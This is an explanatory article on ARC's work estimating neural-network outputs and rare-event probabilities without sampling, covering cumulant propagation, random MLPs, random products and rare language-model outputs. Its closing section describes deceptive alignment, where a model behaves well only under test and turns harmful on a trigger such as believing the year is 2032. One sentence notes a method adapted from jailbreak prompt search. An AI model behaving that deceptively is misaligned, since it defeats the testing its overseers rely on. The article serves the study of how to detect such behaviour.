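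Negative squares can appear even when the circuit contains no bits. Let X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the estimator knows that X and Y have covariance 0.9, and so do Y and Z, but X and Z are not on its list. It treats their covariance as 0 and estimates

E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0 = −1.2.

No real quantities could have these covariances. If X and Z both covary this strongly with Y, their covariance with each other must be at least 0.62. This rules out zero, which would be a sensible default for two quantities we knew nothing about.

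This is the main reason Christiano and colleagues call cumulant propagation inadequate. The impossible probabilities in Neyman's theorem arise only when the estimator hasn't received a proof that rules them out. Here the proof is trivial, but a list of cumulants provides no way to present it.

### Attempts at repair

Correcting a negative estimate for a square by replacing it with 0 would rarely give a plausible estimate, because a square averages 0 only if it is always 0. The replacement also discards whatever the calculation had found, and it breaks linearity. In the last example, the separate estimates for the six terms of the expanded square would still add up to −1.2, while the estimate for the square itself would be 0.

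One could also ignore the covariances that cause trouble. Suppose A, B, C and D have mean zero, A and B have covariance 1, and C and D have covariance 1. Cumulant propagation estimates the average of ABCD as 1 × 1 = 1, while ignoring the covariances gives 0. Christiano and colleagues object that these covariances look like a strong reason to expect a positive average, and that an estimator that ignored them might have to ignore essentially all evidence.

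A more promising approach is to fill in the missing numbers using the maximum-entropy distribution, which is the most uncertain distribution that agrees with everything we know. For X, Y and Z, it gives the missing covariance as 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The estimate for the square is then −1.2 + 1.62 = 0.42, which is at least possible. When the known covariances link each variable to the next in a longer chain, we can calculate this estimate quickly, and it is never negative. For a chain of five variables, again with variances of 1 and known covariances of 0.9, maximum entropy raises the estimated variance of x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ + x₅ from −2.2 to about 1.06.

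For covariances there is also a slower remedy, which is to track every pair. But the same problem arises with higher cumulants, where Christiano and colleagues know of no repair that avoids an exponential slowdown. Suppose X has mean 0, variance 1 and a fourth cumulant of 100, with its third and fifth cumulants equal to 0. The average of X⁴ is then 103. If we set the sixth cumulant to 0 as well, the estimate for X⁶ is 1,515, which leads to

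E[(100X − X³)²] = 10,000 − 200 × 103 + 1,515 = −9,085.

(The 2022 paper prints −8,485, apparently because it uses 100 for the average of X⁴.) The true average of X⁶ must be at least 103², or 10,609, if the variance is 1 and the average of X⁴ is 103.

Maximum entropy doesn't help here, because no distribution attains the maximum. We can get the required average of X⁴ by adding a tiny chance of an enormous value to a Gaussian. The rarer this value is, the closer the entropy gets to that of the Gaussian, which is the highest possible for this variance. But a rarer value also has to be larger, so the average of X⁶ grows without limit. In other cases a maximum-entropy distribution exists, but nobody knows how to calculate it quickly. This happens, for example, when we know the joint distribution of every five of six variables but not the joint cumulant of all six.

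Xu gave Filan a different objection, about irrelevant calculations. Suppose a circuit outputs its two input bits, A and B. Entropy is highest when each bit is 1 half the time, independently of the other. Now add an AND gate that takes A and B as inputs but whose output is unused. Xu said that maximising entropy over everything the circuit calculates would raise the probability that each input is 1 to about 0.6 and introduce a correlation between them, because these changes make the AND gate's output more uncertain. Whether this happens depends on how the entropy is calculated. Adding the entropies of the three bits separately, while keeping A and B independent, does give a probability of about 0.59. The extra gate makes no difference if we use the joint entropy of all three bits, because A and B completely determine its output.

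Partial sums can also give impossible estimates when there are no cumulants to fill in. For example, the 3 × 3 matrix with 1s on the diagonal and −1/2 everywhere else is a possible covariance matrix. The permanent of any covariance matrix is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative, and here it is 1.5. But two of its six terms are −1/8 each, so an estimator that is given only those two terms and adds them up returns −1/4. Christiano and colleagues know a better estimate for some special sets of terms, but not one that works for every set.

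In these examples, the terms calculated so far add up to a negative number, but we know the total is not negative. Some of the missing terms must be positive, but the proof doesn't show how large they are. Returning 0 amounts to guessing that the missing terms exactly cancel the calculated ones. Christiano and colleagues think a better guess should be possible, and that if it isn't, this would cast doubt on their hope of getting reasonable estimates from unfinished calculations. They regard an estimator that respects proofs based on sums of squares as a major step towards formalising the presumption of independence.

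Later work has kept the basic method. Gabriel Wu's *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025) includes covariance propagation in a wider family of methods that follow a network's internal values from layer to layer. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the 2026 algorithm for random networks is also a form of cumulant propagation, and its accuracy depends on new details. ARC says it found these details only after it set out to outperform sampling.

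## Random neural networks and random products, compared with sampling

The multilayer perceptrons that Wu and colleagues analyse take n numbers as input. Each hidden layer multiplies its n inputs by an n × n matrix of weights, then applies a simple activation function to each result. The usual choice here is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. After L hidden layers, a final matrix multiplication produces n outputs. The network's width is n, and its depth is L.

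The inputs are independent standard normal variables. The task is to estimate the average of each output, given the weights, without running the network on any input.

The weights are also random, with mean 0 and variance 2/n, which keeps activations in a ReLU network about the same size from layer to layer. But the estimator receives one particular network's weights and must estimate that network's average output over random inputs. Much of the theory of random networks instead fixes the input and averages over the weights. If we also averaged over the weights here, every output would average zero by symmetry, leaving nothing to estimate.

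With one hidden layer, we can calculate the average output exactly. Suppose one hidden neuron receives 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and another receives 3x₁ − 4x₂. These sums are normal with mean 0 and standard deviations 1 and 5. After ReLU, a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ averages σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. If an output is twice the first neuron minus the second, its average is (2 × 1 − 5)/√(2π), or about −1.2. The two neurons are correlated, but this doesn't change the result, because averages add even when variables are correlated.

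Neurons in a second hidden layer receive weighted sums of ReLU outputs, and these sums are no longer exactly normal. In a wide network they are close to normal, because each adds many small terms with random weights. The algorithm therefore starts from a normal approximation and uses cumulants to describe the departures from it.

### Passing cumulants through the layers

The user picks a maximum order K. With K = 1 the algorithm mainly tracks means, with K = 2 it adds covariances, and with K = 3 it adds the joint cumulants of three neurons. At the input, every variance is 1 and every other cumulant is 0. The algorithm updates the cumulants at each matrix multiplication and each activation function, and returns the means at the output.

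The matrix step introduces no new error. Each new neuron is a weighted sum of old ones, so its mean is the same weighted sum of the old means, and similar rules hold for the higher cumulants. But the step is slow because the tables of cumulants are large. There are n² covariances and n³ third-order cumulants, and updating a full table of order K takes about nᴷ⁺¹ operations.

The activation step is harder because ReLU has a kink at zero. The algorithm rewrites the function as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on. If z is a standard normal variable, any two different polynomials on this list are uncorrelated, so each one adds something separate. For ReLU the sum begins

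0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) − 0.017(z⁴ − 6z² + 3) + …

Now let two neurons receive jointly Gaussian inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. When we multiply their two expansions together and take the average, only matching polynomials contribute, and the covariance of the two outputs is

ρ/4 + 0.0796ρ² + 0.0066ρ⁴ + …

Wu and colleagues derive a general formula for the higher-order cumulants of an activation function's outputs, which adds up all the ways the input cumulants can link the neurons in a group. For three different neurons, one kind of term is the joint input cumulant of all three. Another is a chain, such as the input covariance of neurons 1 and 2 times that of neurons 2 and 3. Because of these chains, the outputs have nonzero third-order cumulants even if the inputs are exactly Gaussian.

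### Why repeated neurons cause trouble

The algorithm has to truncate these infinite sums. This causes little error for two different neurons, because their correlation ρ is typically around 1/√n, or 1/16 at width 256, so its powers shrink quickly. But a neuron's variance is its covariance with itself, where ρ = 1 and the powers don't shrink.

| Terms kept | Two different neurons, ρ = 1/16 | One neuron with itself, ρ = 1 |
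|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0.01563 | 0.250 |
| ρ and ρ² | 0.01594 | 0.330 |
| ρ, ρ² and ρ⁴ | 0.01594 | 0.336 |
| All | 0.01594 | 0.341 |

With one term, the estimated covariance of the two different neurons is 2 per cent too low, and this error shrinks as the network gets wider. The estimated variance is 27 per cent too low at any width. The same problem affects every higher cumulant in which a neuron appears more than once.

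The remedy is to calculate such cumulants from powers of the activation function. A variance is the average of the square minus the square of the average. For ReLU with a standard normal input, the average of the square is exactly 1/2, so the variance is 1/2 − 1/(2π), or 0.341, with no infinite sum to cut short. Similarly, if neuron X appears twice and neuron Y once, then

κ(X, X, Y) = Cov(X², Y) − 2E[X]·Cov(X, Y).

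Each covariance on the right is between two different neurons, so its sums converge quickly. Wu and colleagues use the term "power cumulants" for cumulants like these, which involve powers of distinct neurons.

A second adjustment concerns the cumulants that the algorithm drops. The square of a covariance between different neurons is typically about 1/n, and each further order brings another factor of 1/n. If the algorithm stops at order K, the cumulants at the first order it drops therefore typically have squares of about 1/nᴷ. The exceptions are cumulants in which the neurons come in pairs, such as κ(X, X, Y, Y), whose squares are larger by a factor of n. These occur only at even orders, so they are a problem when K is odd and the first order dropped is even.

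For odd K, the algorithm therefore also tracks the sum of all these paired cumulants, a single number called the full trace. With K = 1, it is the sum of the variances. One number is enough because the next random weight matrix mixes all the neurons together, so dividing the sum evenly among them is a good approximation. In the first hidden layer, each neuron's input has a variance of about 2, so its ReLU output averages about 0.56. Without the trace, the algorithm has to use a default variance of 1 and estimates this average as 0.40, however wide the network is.

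### A cheaper way to store the cumulants

At width 256, a full table of third-order cumulants has 16.8 million entries, and a full table of fourth-order cumulants has 4.3 billion. Many entries are duplicates because the order of the neurons doesn't matter, but even without the duplicates, the matrix step takes most of the running time.

The tables can be factorised, though. A chain of covariances is already a product of smaller tables, and the other new third-order terms from an activation function can take a similar form. The algorithm can therefore store the third-order table as a list of triples of vectors, with the number of triples proportional to n, instead of as n³ entries. To pass the table through a weight matrix, it multiplies each vector by that matrix, which takes about n³ operations in total instead of n⁴. This factorised version returns the same estimate as the basic one.

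Each layer adds new triples, which the algorithm must carry through all later layers. Its running time therefore grows with the square of the depth, while the basic version's grows linearly. In theory, factorising saves a factor of n, which is 256 at this width. But the leading terms of Wu and colleagues' operation counts imply a saving of only about fivefold for K = 3 with 4 hidden layers, and the saving disappears somewhere between 20 and 30 layers.

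An augmented version tracks more of the next order than a single trace. It is more accurate for a given K but needs more computation.

### What the theorems guarantee

Sampling needs 1/ε² runs to reach a mean squared error of ε². Each run takes about n² operations per layer, so the total running time is proportional to n²/ε². The running times below are for a fixed depth and an error of about 1/nᴷ, with constant factors left out.

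| Method | Running time for an error of 1/nᴷ |
|---|---|
| Sampling | nᴷ⁺² |
| Basic algorithm | nᴷ⁺¹ |
| Factorised algorithm, K ≥ 3 | nᴷ |

The general guarantees are weaker than this because K has to be a whole number. Someone who wants an error slightly below 1/n³ has to use K = 4, which takes as much time as getting an error of 1/n⁴. Wu and colleagues prove that, even in the worst case, the basic algorithm achieves an error of ε² in time n²/ε², which only matches sampling. The factorised algorithm takes time n/ε², which is n times faster.

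Both theorems require the depth to stay fixed while the width grows, and the activation functions to be polynomials. The faster result also requires ε² to be no larger than about 1/n². If someone needs less accuracy, covariance propagation (K = 2) does more computation than necessary, and factorising doesn't speed it up. But ε can't shrink faster than every fixed power of 1/n, because K would then grow without limit. The error is also an average over random weights, so the error for a particular network could be larger.

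ReLU is not a polynomial, so the theorems don't cover the networks that Wu and colleagues mainly tested. They believe the proofs would extend to general activation functions with more effort. For now, the evidence about ReLU comes from experiments.

### Results at width 256

They built ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers, and ran each version of the algorithm with K from 1 to 4. They averaged the squared errors over all the outputs and over five random sets of weights. To find the true averages, they used 2³⁴ samples (about 17 billion), which took far more computation than any of the tested algorithms could use. They then divided each error by the variance of a single run, so that sampling with N samples scores exactly 1/N.

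They measured compute in floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. Because the error of sampling is inversely proportional to the compute it uses, an error 100 times smaller with the same compute is equivalent to the same error with a hundredth of the compute.

| Hidden layers | Factorised algorithms compared with sampling, width 256 |
|---|---|
| 2 | Better by a factor of about 1,000 |
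| 4 | Better by a factor of about 10 to 100 |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once K reaches 4 |

With 4 hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

Wu and colleagues also tested quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its sample points more evenly than random sampling does. It improved on plain random sampling by a factor of 1 to 10. Most of the advantage over sampling therefore remains at 2 layers, but quasi-Monte Carlo could account for a fair part of the smaller gains at 4 layers. Results were similar with two other activation functions, GELU and tanh.

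In networks with 4 hidden layers, the error fell in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n grew, as the theory predicts. When Wu and colleagues removed both the power cumulants and the extra trace, the error stopped falling with width, and the algorithm could no longer compete with sampling. This is good evidence that the error analysis was necessary, because both versions rest on the same plausible idea of passing cumulants from layer to layer.

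The operation counts somewhat favor the new algorithms. The covariance of two neurons is the same in either order, so an efficient program would calculate it only once. Wu and colleagues' program also calculates the duplicates, but their counts omit this extra work. For the matrix step on fourth-order cumulants in a wide network, they count only 5/32 of the operations the program performs.

On Nvidia's B200 processors, the algorithms' running times were generally worse than expected from the operation counts. The algorithms still beat sampling on networks with 2 hidden layers, but ARC says they often take longer than sampling to reach the same error. Most of the time goes on a small fraction of the operations, which the program handles inefficiently. Wu and colleagues expect a better program would bring the times closer to the counts, but they haven't written one.

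### Deep and narrow networks

The error grows with depth, roughly in proportion to Lᴷ in the experiments. Wu and colleagues conjecture that it is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where the constant depends only on K. Doubling the depth of an already deep network would then multiply the error by about 4 for K = 2 and by about 16 for K = 4. The accuracy of sampling doesn't depend on depth, and the computation it requires grows only in proportion to depth.

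If the conjecture is right, tracking more cumulants helps only when the network is much wider than it is deep. With 12 hidden layers and a width of 16, L/n is 3/4, so each further order shrinks (L/n)ᴷ by only a quarter, and a larger constant could easily outweigh that gain. In the experiments, raising K sometimes made the estimates for narrow networks worse. It is an open question whether any method of this kind can match sampling as the depth grows, or at ever higher accuracy for a network of fixed width.

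ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning contests, are now holding a contest to estimate the average outputs of random ReLU networks within a fixed budget of operations. Entrants may use any method, including sampling. The first networks had 8 hidden layers of width 256. In its announcement, ARC conceded that its own methods "break down as the depth grows", but it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

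The next round, Phase 1, kept the width at 256 and raised the depth to 32. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in that round tended to be variations of sampling. For Phase 2, the organisers changed the width to 1,024 and the depth to 16 to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. This lowers L/n from 1/8 to 1/64. The budget is still roughly 65,000 runs of the network. AIcrowd still expects depth to be a challenge. Entries are open until 17 October 2026.

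The Phase 1 outcome is some evidence against ARC's expectation, at least for deep networks. But the contest was short, and there may be a better algorithm than the ones entrants found.

### Training a network on the estimates

Training usually adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its average error, which the trainer estimates at each step from a small batch of sampled inputs. An estimate from cumulant propagation can replace this sampled estimate because it is a formula in the weights, so one can calculate how it would change if each weight changed slightly.

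Wu and colleagues tried this on distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. The teacher was a random ReLU network whose hidden layers had 16 neurons, and the student's had 8. Both had 4 hidden layers. The aim was to minimise the average squared difference between their outputs, which for an output A of the teacher and the matching output B of the student is

E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

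Every term on the right is a mean, a variance or a covariance. To get the covariance between the teacher and student networks, they treated the two as halves of one larger network that receives the same input twice, and ran covariance propagation on it.

For comparison, they trained the same kind of student in the ordinary way, with batches of 36 samples, which required about as much computation per step. Both methods took 256 steps, and the researchers tuned the step size for each. Training on the estimates worked well but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

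They suggest two reasons. First, the algorithm has good guarantees only for random weights, and the student's weights stop being random as it learns. Second, sampling estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so their errors partly cancel over many steps. Cumulant propagation has no random error, but it has a bias, which can push the weights the same way at every step.

The test was also small, with one simple task and networks far narrower than those on which the algorithm does best. It shows that training on such estimates is possible, but gives no reason yet to prefer them. According to Wu and colleagues, the estimates are most attractive for training against rare but serious events, because the algorithm's advantage over sampling is larger for small probabilities.

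### Earlier covariance methods

Researchers were passing means and variances through neural networks long before ARC existed. Frey and Hinton published formulas for ReLU and several other activation functions in 1999, and Gast and Roth developed the approach for modern networks in 2018. In 2024 Wright, Nakahira and Moura derived a formula for the covariances too. The series in ρ above comes from this formula, which is a special case of the general formula for higher cumulants.

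Wu and colleagues also describe a 2022 paper by Fischer and others as taking a very similar approach to theirs. The paper explains how to use Hermite expansions to pass cumulants through a multilayer perceptron. Fischer and others trained small networks this way, on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, but their program and error analysis only go up to covariances.

Kuang and Lin's 2026 method also ignores third- and higher-order cumulants, but it calculates the covariances between different neurons exactly instead of cutting the series short. In the table above, this would remove the 2 per cent error in the left-hand column. Wu and colleagues find that in wide random networks, this correction matters less than the ignored cumulants, so it would barely change the mean squared error.

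Their contribution is therefore to extend the method to any order and to prove how the error falls as the order and width increase. The earlier methods had no comparable guarantee of beating sampling at high accuracy.

### Products of random factors

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* applies a similar approach to three problems that have nothing to do with the layers of a deep network. In each one, the quantity is the average over x of a product

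F(c₁, x) · F(c₂, x) · … · F(cₖ, x),

where F is a simple function and c₁ to cₖ are random but known to the estimator. As with the random networks, the goal is a low mean squared error on average over the random c's, and the estimator takes no further arguments as input.

In the halfspace problem, each cᵢ is a random direction in n-dimensional space. The plane through the origin perpendicular to cᵢ divides the space in two, and F is 1 if the point x lies on the same side as cᵢ and 0 otherwise. The average is the fraction of points that lie on the same side as cᵢ for all k planes. Presuming independence gives 1/2ᵏ, but if two directions are 60 degrees apart, the true fraction for that pair is 1/3 instead of 1/4. The average is also the chance that all k neurons in a single layer of a ReLU network are active at once.

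In random #3-SAT, each cᵢ is a random clause with three variables, x is a random assignment of true and false, and F is 1 if the assignment makes the clause true. The average product is the fraction of assignments that satisfy the whole formula. The third problem is the permanent of a random matrix of 0s and 1s. Here cᵢ is row i, x is a random way of giving each row a different column, and F is the row's entry in its column. Multiplying the average product by n! gives the permanent.

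ARC's method multiplies the factors one at a time. Each multiplication makes the result a more complicated function of x, and without simplification its description would grow exponentially. The estimator therefore simplifies the result after each exact multiplication, an approach ARC calls deduction–projection. Cumulant propagation in neural networks has the same form, since it drops the less important terms after each layer.

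The difficult question is what to drop. We can see how ARC answers it by writing out a single clause. With +1 for true and −1 for false, "x or y or z" is the function

7/8 + (x + y + z)/8 − (xy + xz + yz)/8 + xyz/8,

which is 0 when all three variables are −1 and 1 in every other case. For "not x or y or z", we change the sign of x throughout. To find the average of the product of the two clauses, we multiply each pair of matching coefficients and add up the results, because all the other terms average zero. The constants give 7/8 × 7/8 = 49/64, which is the estimate from presuming independence. The seven other pairs each give 1/64 or −1/64, and together they come to −1/64. The total is 48/64, or 3/4, which is correct, since six of the eight assignments satisfy both clauses.

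The same rule applies partway through a long formula. Suppose the estimator has multiplied the first half of the clauses together and can keep only some of the resulting coefficients. Each coefficient affects the answer only through the matching coefficient in the second half, which hasn't been multiplied out yet. Because the clauses in the second half are random, the average squared coefficient there is the same for every combination of three variables. With 100 variables, there are 161,700 such combinations. The squares of a formula's coefficients add up to at most 1, so this average is at most 1/161,700. Dropping the coefficient of one such combination from the first half therefore adds very little error.

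For the other problems, ARC uses linear algebra to find the building blocks that take the place of x, xy and xyz. They are the functions whose coefficients in the remaining factors are uncorrelated. The estimator keeps the functions with the largest average squared coefficients, and the largest average squared coefficient among those it drops limits the resulting error. ARC calls this mechanistic L² sketching. The estimator must also calculate the coefficients quickly, which ARC has generally managed only for problems with a lot of symmetry.

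ARC reports that its methods roughly match or outperform sampling on halfspaces and #3-SAT, up to logarithmic factors. It has two algorithms for #3-SAT. One relies on the problem's symmetry, and the other simulates random walks. The more general form of the random-walk algorithm allows non-constant coefficients of any size, as long as each factor of the product has few of them and their signs are random.

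ARC's algorithm for permanents of 0s and 1s is further behind sampling than its other two algorithms. The problem has a kind of symmetry that doesn't quite fit the framework ARC uses for those. If the entries are +1 and −1 instead, matching sampling is trivial. The n! products in the permanent are then uncorrelated and have mean zero, so an estimator that returns 0 for their average has a mean squared error of only 1/n!. Sampling would need n! draws, as many as there are products, to do as well.

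## Probabilities too small to find by sampling

Always guessing that a rare event has probability zero can be more accurate than estimating its probability by sampling. Suppose we estimate an event's probability p by the fraction of N random cases in which it happens. This estimate has a mean squared error of p(1 − p)/N, or about p/N when p is small. Guessing zero has a squared error of p², which is smaller when p is below about 1/N.

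For example, suppose we take N = 65,536 samples to estimate a probability p of one in ten million. There is a 99.3 per cent chance that the event never happens in the samples, in which case the estimate is zero. If it happens once, the estimate is 1/65,536, which is about 150 times too high. These occasional large overestimates make the root mean squared error about 12 times p. In general, this error is about 1/√(Np) as a fraction of p, so reducing it to 10 per cent takes about 100/p samples, which is a billion here.

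An estimate of zero is still useless to anyone who needs to know how rare an event is. If a model will run a billion times, an event with probability one in a million will happen about 1,000 times, and an event with probability one in a billion about once. Guessing zero for both gives squared errors of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁸. Both errors look negligible, and their average depends almost entirely on the more common event.

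Dividing each error by the true probability puts the two events on the same scale, and both guesses are then 100 per cent off. But if the true probability is one in a million, an estimate of two in a million is also 100 per cent off, though it is far more informative than an estimate of zero. The natural logarithm of the ratio between estimate and truth distinguishes these two estimates. Its absolute value is 0.7 for an estimate that is twice the truth, 6.9 for one that is a thousand times too low, and infinite for zero.

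### The first test on language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton (October 2024), compared several ways of estimating probabilities too small to find by sampling. A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of text, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next one. Wu and Hilton always took the token with the highest logit, so the output depended only on the input. The task was to estimate how often the model would output a particular target token on inputs drawn at random from a given distribution.

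The experiments used three small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, with 1, 2 and 4 layers. There were eight input distributions, each with independent tokens. One produced random hexadecimal characters, and another produced "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by random capitals and punctuation. For each distribution, 256 target tokens were chosen with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, as measured by running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. The estimators could use only as much computation as about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, so plain sampling would usually return zero.

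Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the event more common, then corrects for the change. For example, the chance that 20 fair coins all land heads is about one in a million. If we flip biased coins that land heads 90 per cent of the time, all 20 land heads about 12 per cent of the time. We count each such result as (0.5/0.9)²⁰, the ratio of its probabilities under fair and biased coins, instead of as 1. The estimate is then correct on average, and 100 sets of flips give a typical error of about 27 per cent. With fair coins, the same accuracy would take about 14 million sets.

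The way to bias the draws is obvious for coins. For a language model, Wu and Hilton used gradients, which estimate how much the target's logit would change if one input token were replaced by another. Their first method makes a token more likely at a given position if it tends to raise the target's logit, but still draws the token at each position independently. Their second method favours whole inputs that give the target a high logit, so it can also find tokens that matter only in combination. It explores these inputs by a random walk that changes one token at a time, choosing the changes with a technique adapted from one for finding prompts that get past a model's safety training.

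The other two methods use activation extrapolation. They run the model on ordinary random inputs, fit a distribution to its internal values or logits, and calculate the probability of the rare output under that distribution. They therefore don't need to find an input that produces the rare output. The simpler method measures how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit on each input and treats this gap as normally distributed.

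The better one, quadratic logit decomposition, applies the presumption of independence. It takes activations, the lists of internal values from which the model calculates its logits, and rescales them so that their components are uncorrelated. It then splits each activation into a part a along one chosen direction and a remainder b, and combines every a with every b. The estimate is the fraction of these combinations that would make the model output the target.

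For example, suppose the target comes out only when a and b are both unusually large, and each is large in one of every 1,000 inputs, independently of the other. In 10,000 inputs, we should see about ten large a's and ten large b's, but almost certainly no input with both. Pairing every a with every b gives 100 million combinations, about 100 of which have both parts large, so the estimate is about one in a million, which is correct. With sorting, this takes time roughly proportional to the number of real inputs instead of its square.

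### How the methods scored

If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, Wu and Hilton's score, the Itakura–Saito loss, is r − ln r − 1. This is zero when the estimate is right, and it depends only on the ratio, so a tenfold error costs the same at one in a billion as at one in 100,000. (ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a post about the paper, prints the ratio the other way up, which seems to be a slip.)

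| Estimate | Relative error | Size of logarithm | Itakura–Saito loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the truth | 100% | 0.7 | 0.19 |
| Half the truth | 50% | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| 10 times the truth | 900% | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| A tenth of the truth | 90% | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| A thousandth of the truth | 99.9% | 6.9 | 992 |
| Zero | 100% | infinite | infinite |

The methods often returned zero, which would have made their loss infinite. So before scoring, Wu and Hilton replaced each estimate x with axᶜ + b, choosing the constants a, b and c to minimize the loss on the other target tokens.

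Both importance-sampling methods had a lower loss than quadratic logit decomposition, which did better than the normal fit. The normal fit was barely better than guessing the best constant, which is about what plain sampling amounts to after the adjustment. The token-by-token version of importance sampling did better on the smaller models, while the random-walk version did better on the larger ones. ARC thinks this is because larger models depend more on how tokens interact. The results varied a good deal between input distributions.

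In the forum thread *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, someone who had worked on ARC's agenda calls the ranking a negative but inconclusive result for heuristic estimation, because the method inspired by ARC's ideas did worse than the baseline. But the comparison was a weak test of reasoning about a network's structure. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) said that the methods he hopes for would make far more use of the intermediate layers, whereas quadratic logit decomposition uses only the last one.

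ARC prefers activation methods mainly because importance sampling can't work when nobody can find an input that triggers the event. In ARC's example, nobody can feasibly find an input to SHA-256 that gives a particular output, but the presumption of independence still gives that output a probability of 1/2²⁵⁶.

### A different ranking in 2026

Parulekar and Liu (2026) reran the comparison in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They object to Wu and Hilton's adjustment of the estimates because choosing a, b and c requires the true probabilities of other rare tokens, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu also replaced the score with one that stays finite when the estimate is zero and has a setting for how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

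They also added a method that searches among activations instead of inputs. It fits a distribution to real activations, draws many new ones from it, and discards those furthest from producing the target token. It then replaces the discarded activations with altered copies of the rest, and repeats the discarding and replacing until the activations produce the target token. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions kept in each round. If half are kept each time for 30 rounds, the estimate is 1/2³⁰, or about one in a billion.

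When overestimates and underestimates are penalized about equally, the new method had the lowest loss on the 1- and 4-layer models and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the 2-layer model. When underestimates are penalized much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better because its estimates tend to be too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu attribute the overestimates to the presumption of independence. Rescaling makes the two parts of an activation uncorrelated, but they may still depend on each other.

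The importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The 2024 adjustment replaced each zero with the positive constant b, which may explain much of the difference between the two rankings. The measured probabilities of the rarest tokens are also uncertain. A token with a probability of one in a billion should appear only about four times in 2³² inputs, so its measured probability has a standard error of about 48 per cent. Parulekar and Liu say this error is small compared with the estimators' errors on individual tokens.

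The new method is slower than quadratic logit decomposition, its errors vary more from token to token, and the extreme activations it finds may not correspond to any possible text. So far, all the evidence from this benchmark comes from models with at most four layers.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues also use importance sampling, but they fix the prompt and estimate how often a model that picks its words partly at random will give a harmful answer. They adjust the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from this altered model, and reweight the results. According to Parulekar and Liu, this takes far fewer samples than querying the original model repeatedly.

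### Rare events in random networks

The cumulant algorithm for random MLPs can also estimate probabilities. Wu and colleagues tested this on networks with 4 hidden layers of width 256. They replaced the last activation function with one that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so its average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3.

They tracked cumulants up to the third order, which took about as much computation as 5,695 samples. With that many samples, plain sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. The cumulant algorithm had a relative error of less than 30 per cent for probabilities 100 times lower, around 1 in 570,000. At that probability, the typical error of plain sampling is ten times the true value, and reducing it to 30 per cent would take about 6.3 million samples. The algorithm also beat all the other methods they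 tested down to a probability of roughly 1 in 57 million. For much rarer events, no method was significantly better than guessing zero.

Two of the other methods help explain the result. Each estimates the distribution of the threshold's input from samples, then calculates the chance that it exceeds 3. One uses only the mean and variance and assumes a normal distribution, while the other also uses the third cumulant, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. Using the third cumulant improved the estimates, and calculating it from the weights rather than from samples improved them further. For the normal approximation, calculating the mean and variance from the weights was about as accurate as estimating them from samples, so most of its error came from ignoring the higher cumulants.

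A slight skew changes the probabilities of rare events proportionally much more than those of common ones. Suppose a variable has mean 0, variance 1 and a third cumulant of 0.1. The usual first correction to the normal approximation raises the estimated probability that the variable exceeds 2 by about 12 per cent, from 2.3 to 2.5 per cent. It raises the estimated probability that the variable exceeds 4.5 by about 150 per cent, from 3.4 to 8.5 in a million.

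These results look much better than those of 2024, but the problem was far easier. In a wide random MLP, the inputs to each neuron stay close to normally distributed, so a few cumulants describe them well. Trained weights have structure that this analysis doesn't cover. Hilton said that he and Gabriel Wu had first tried to model a language model's logits as normally distributed, but the bulk of the distribution predicted its tails poorly. Parulekar and Liu likewise found that a few components of the activations had far larger values than the rest.

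Wu and colleagues also compared their cumulant algorithm with weaker methods. They tested it against plain sampling and extrapolation, but not against importance sampling, which had done best in 2024. So their experiment doesn't show whether the algorithm would beat a good importance sampler, even on random networks.

### What the estimates are for

ARC wants such estimates to help find and reduce rare but catastrophic behaviour, which it says training and ordinary testing may miss. A model may run on far more inputs in use than in training, so an event too rare to appear in training could still happen. Conditions may also change and make the event more common, for example if someone chooses inputs to cause it. ARC is most concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only while it seems to be in training or under test.

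Hilton illustrates this with a model that behaves normally until it concludes that the year is 2032. A tester could give it newspaper articles with altered dates, but a capable model might notice other details that don't fit, such as the name of the president. Hilton proposes randomising the details that the tester can't get right, instead of looking for one convincing set of articles. If there are three such details, each with 1,000 options of which one is convincing, about one set in a billion will be convincing, and sampling would probably never produce it. But an estimator that examined the network might find three neurons that each check one detail, and work out that harmful behaviour would follow if all three were active.

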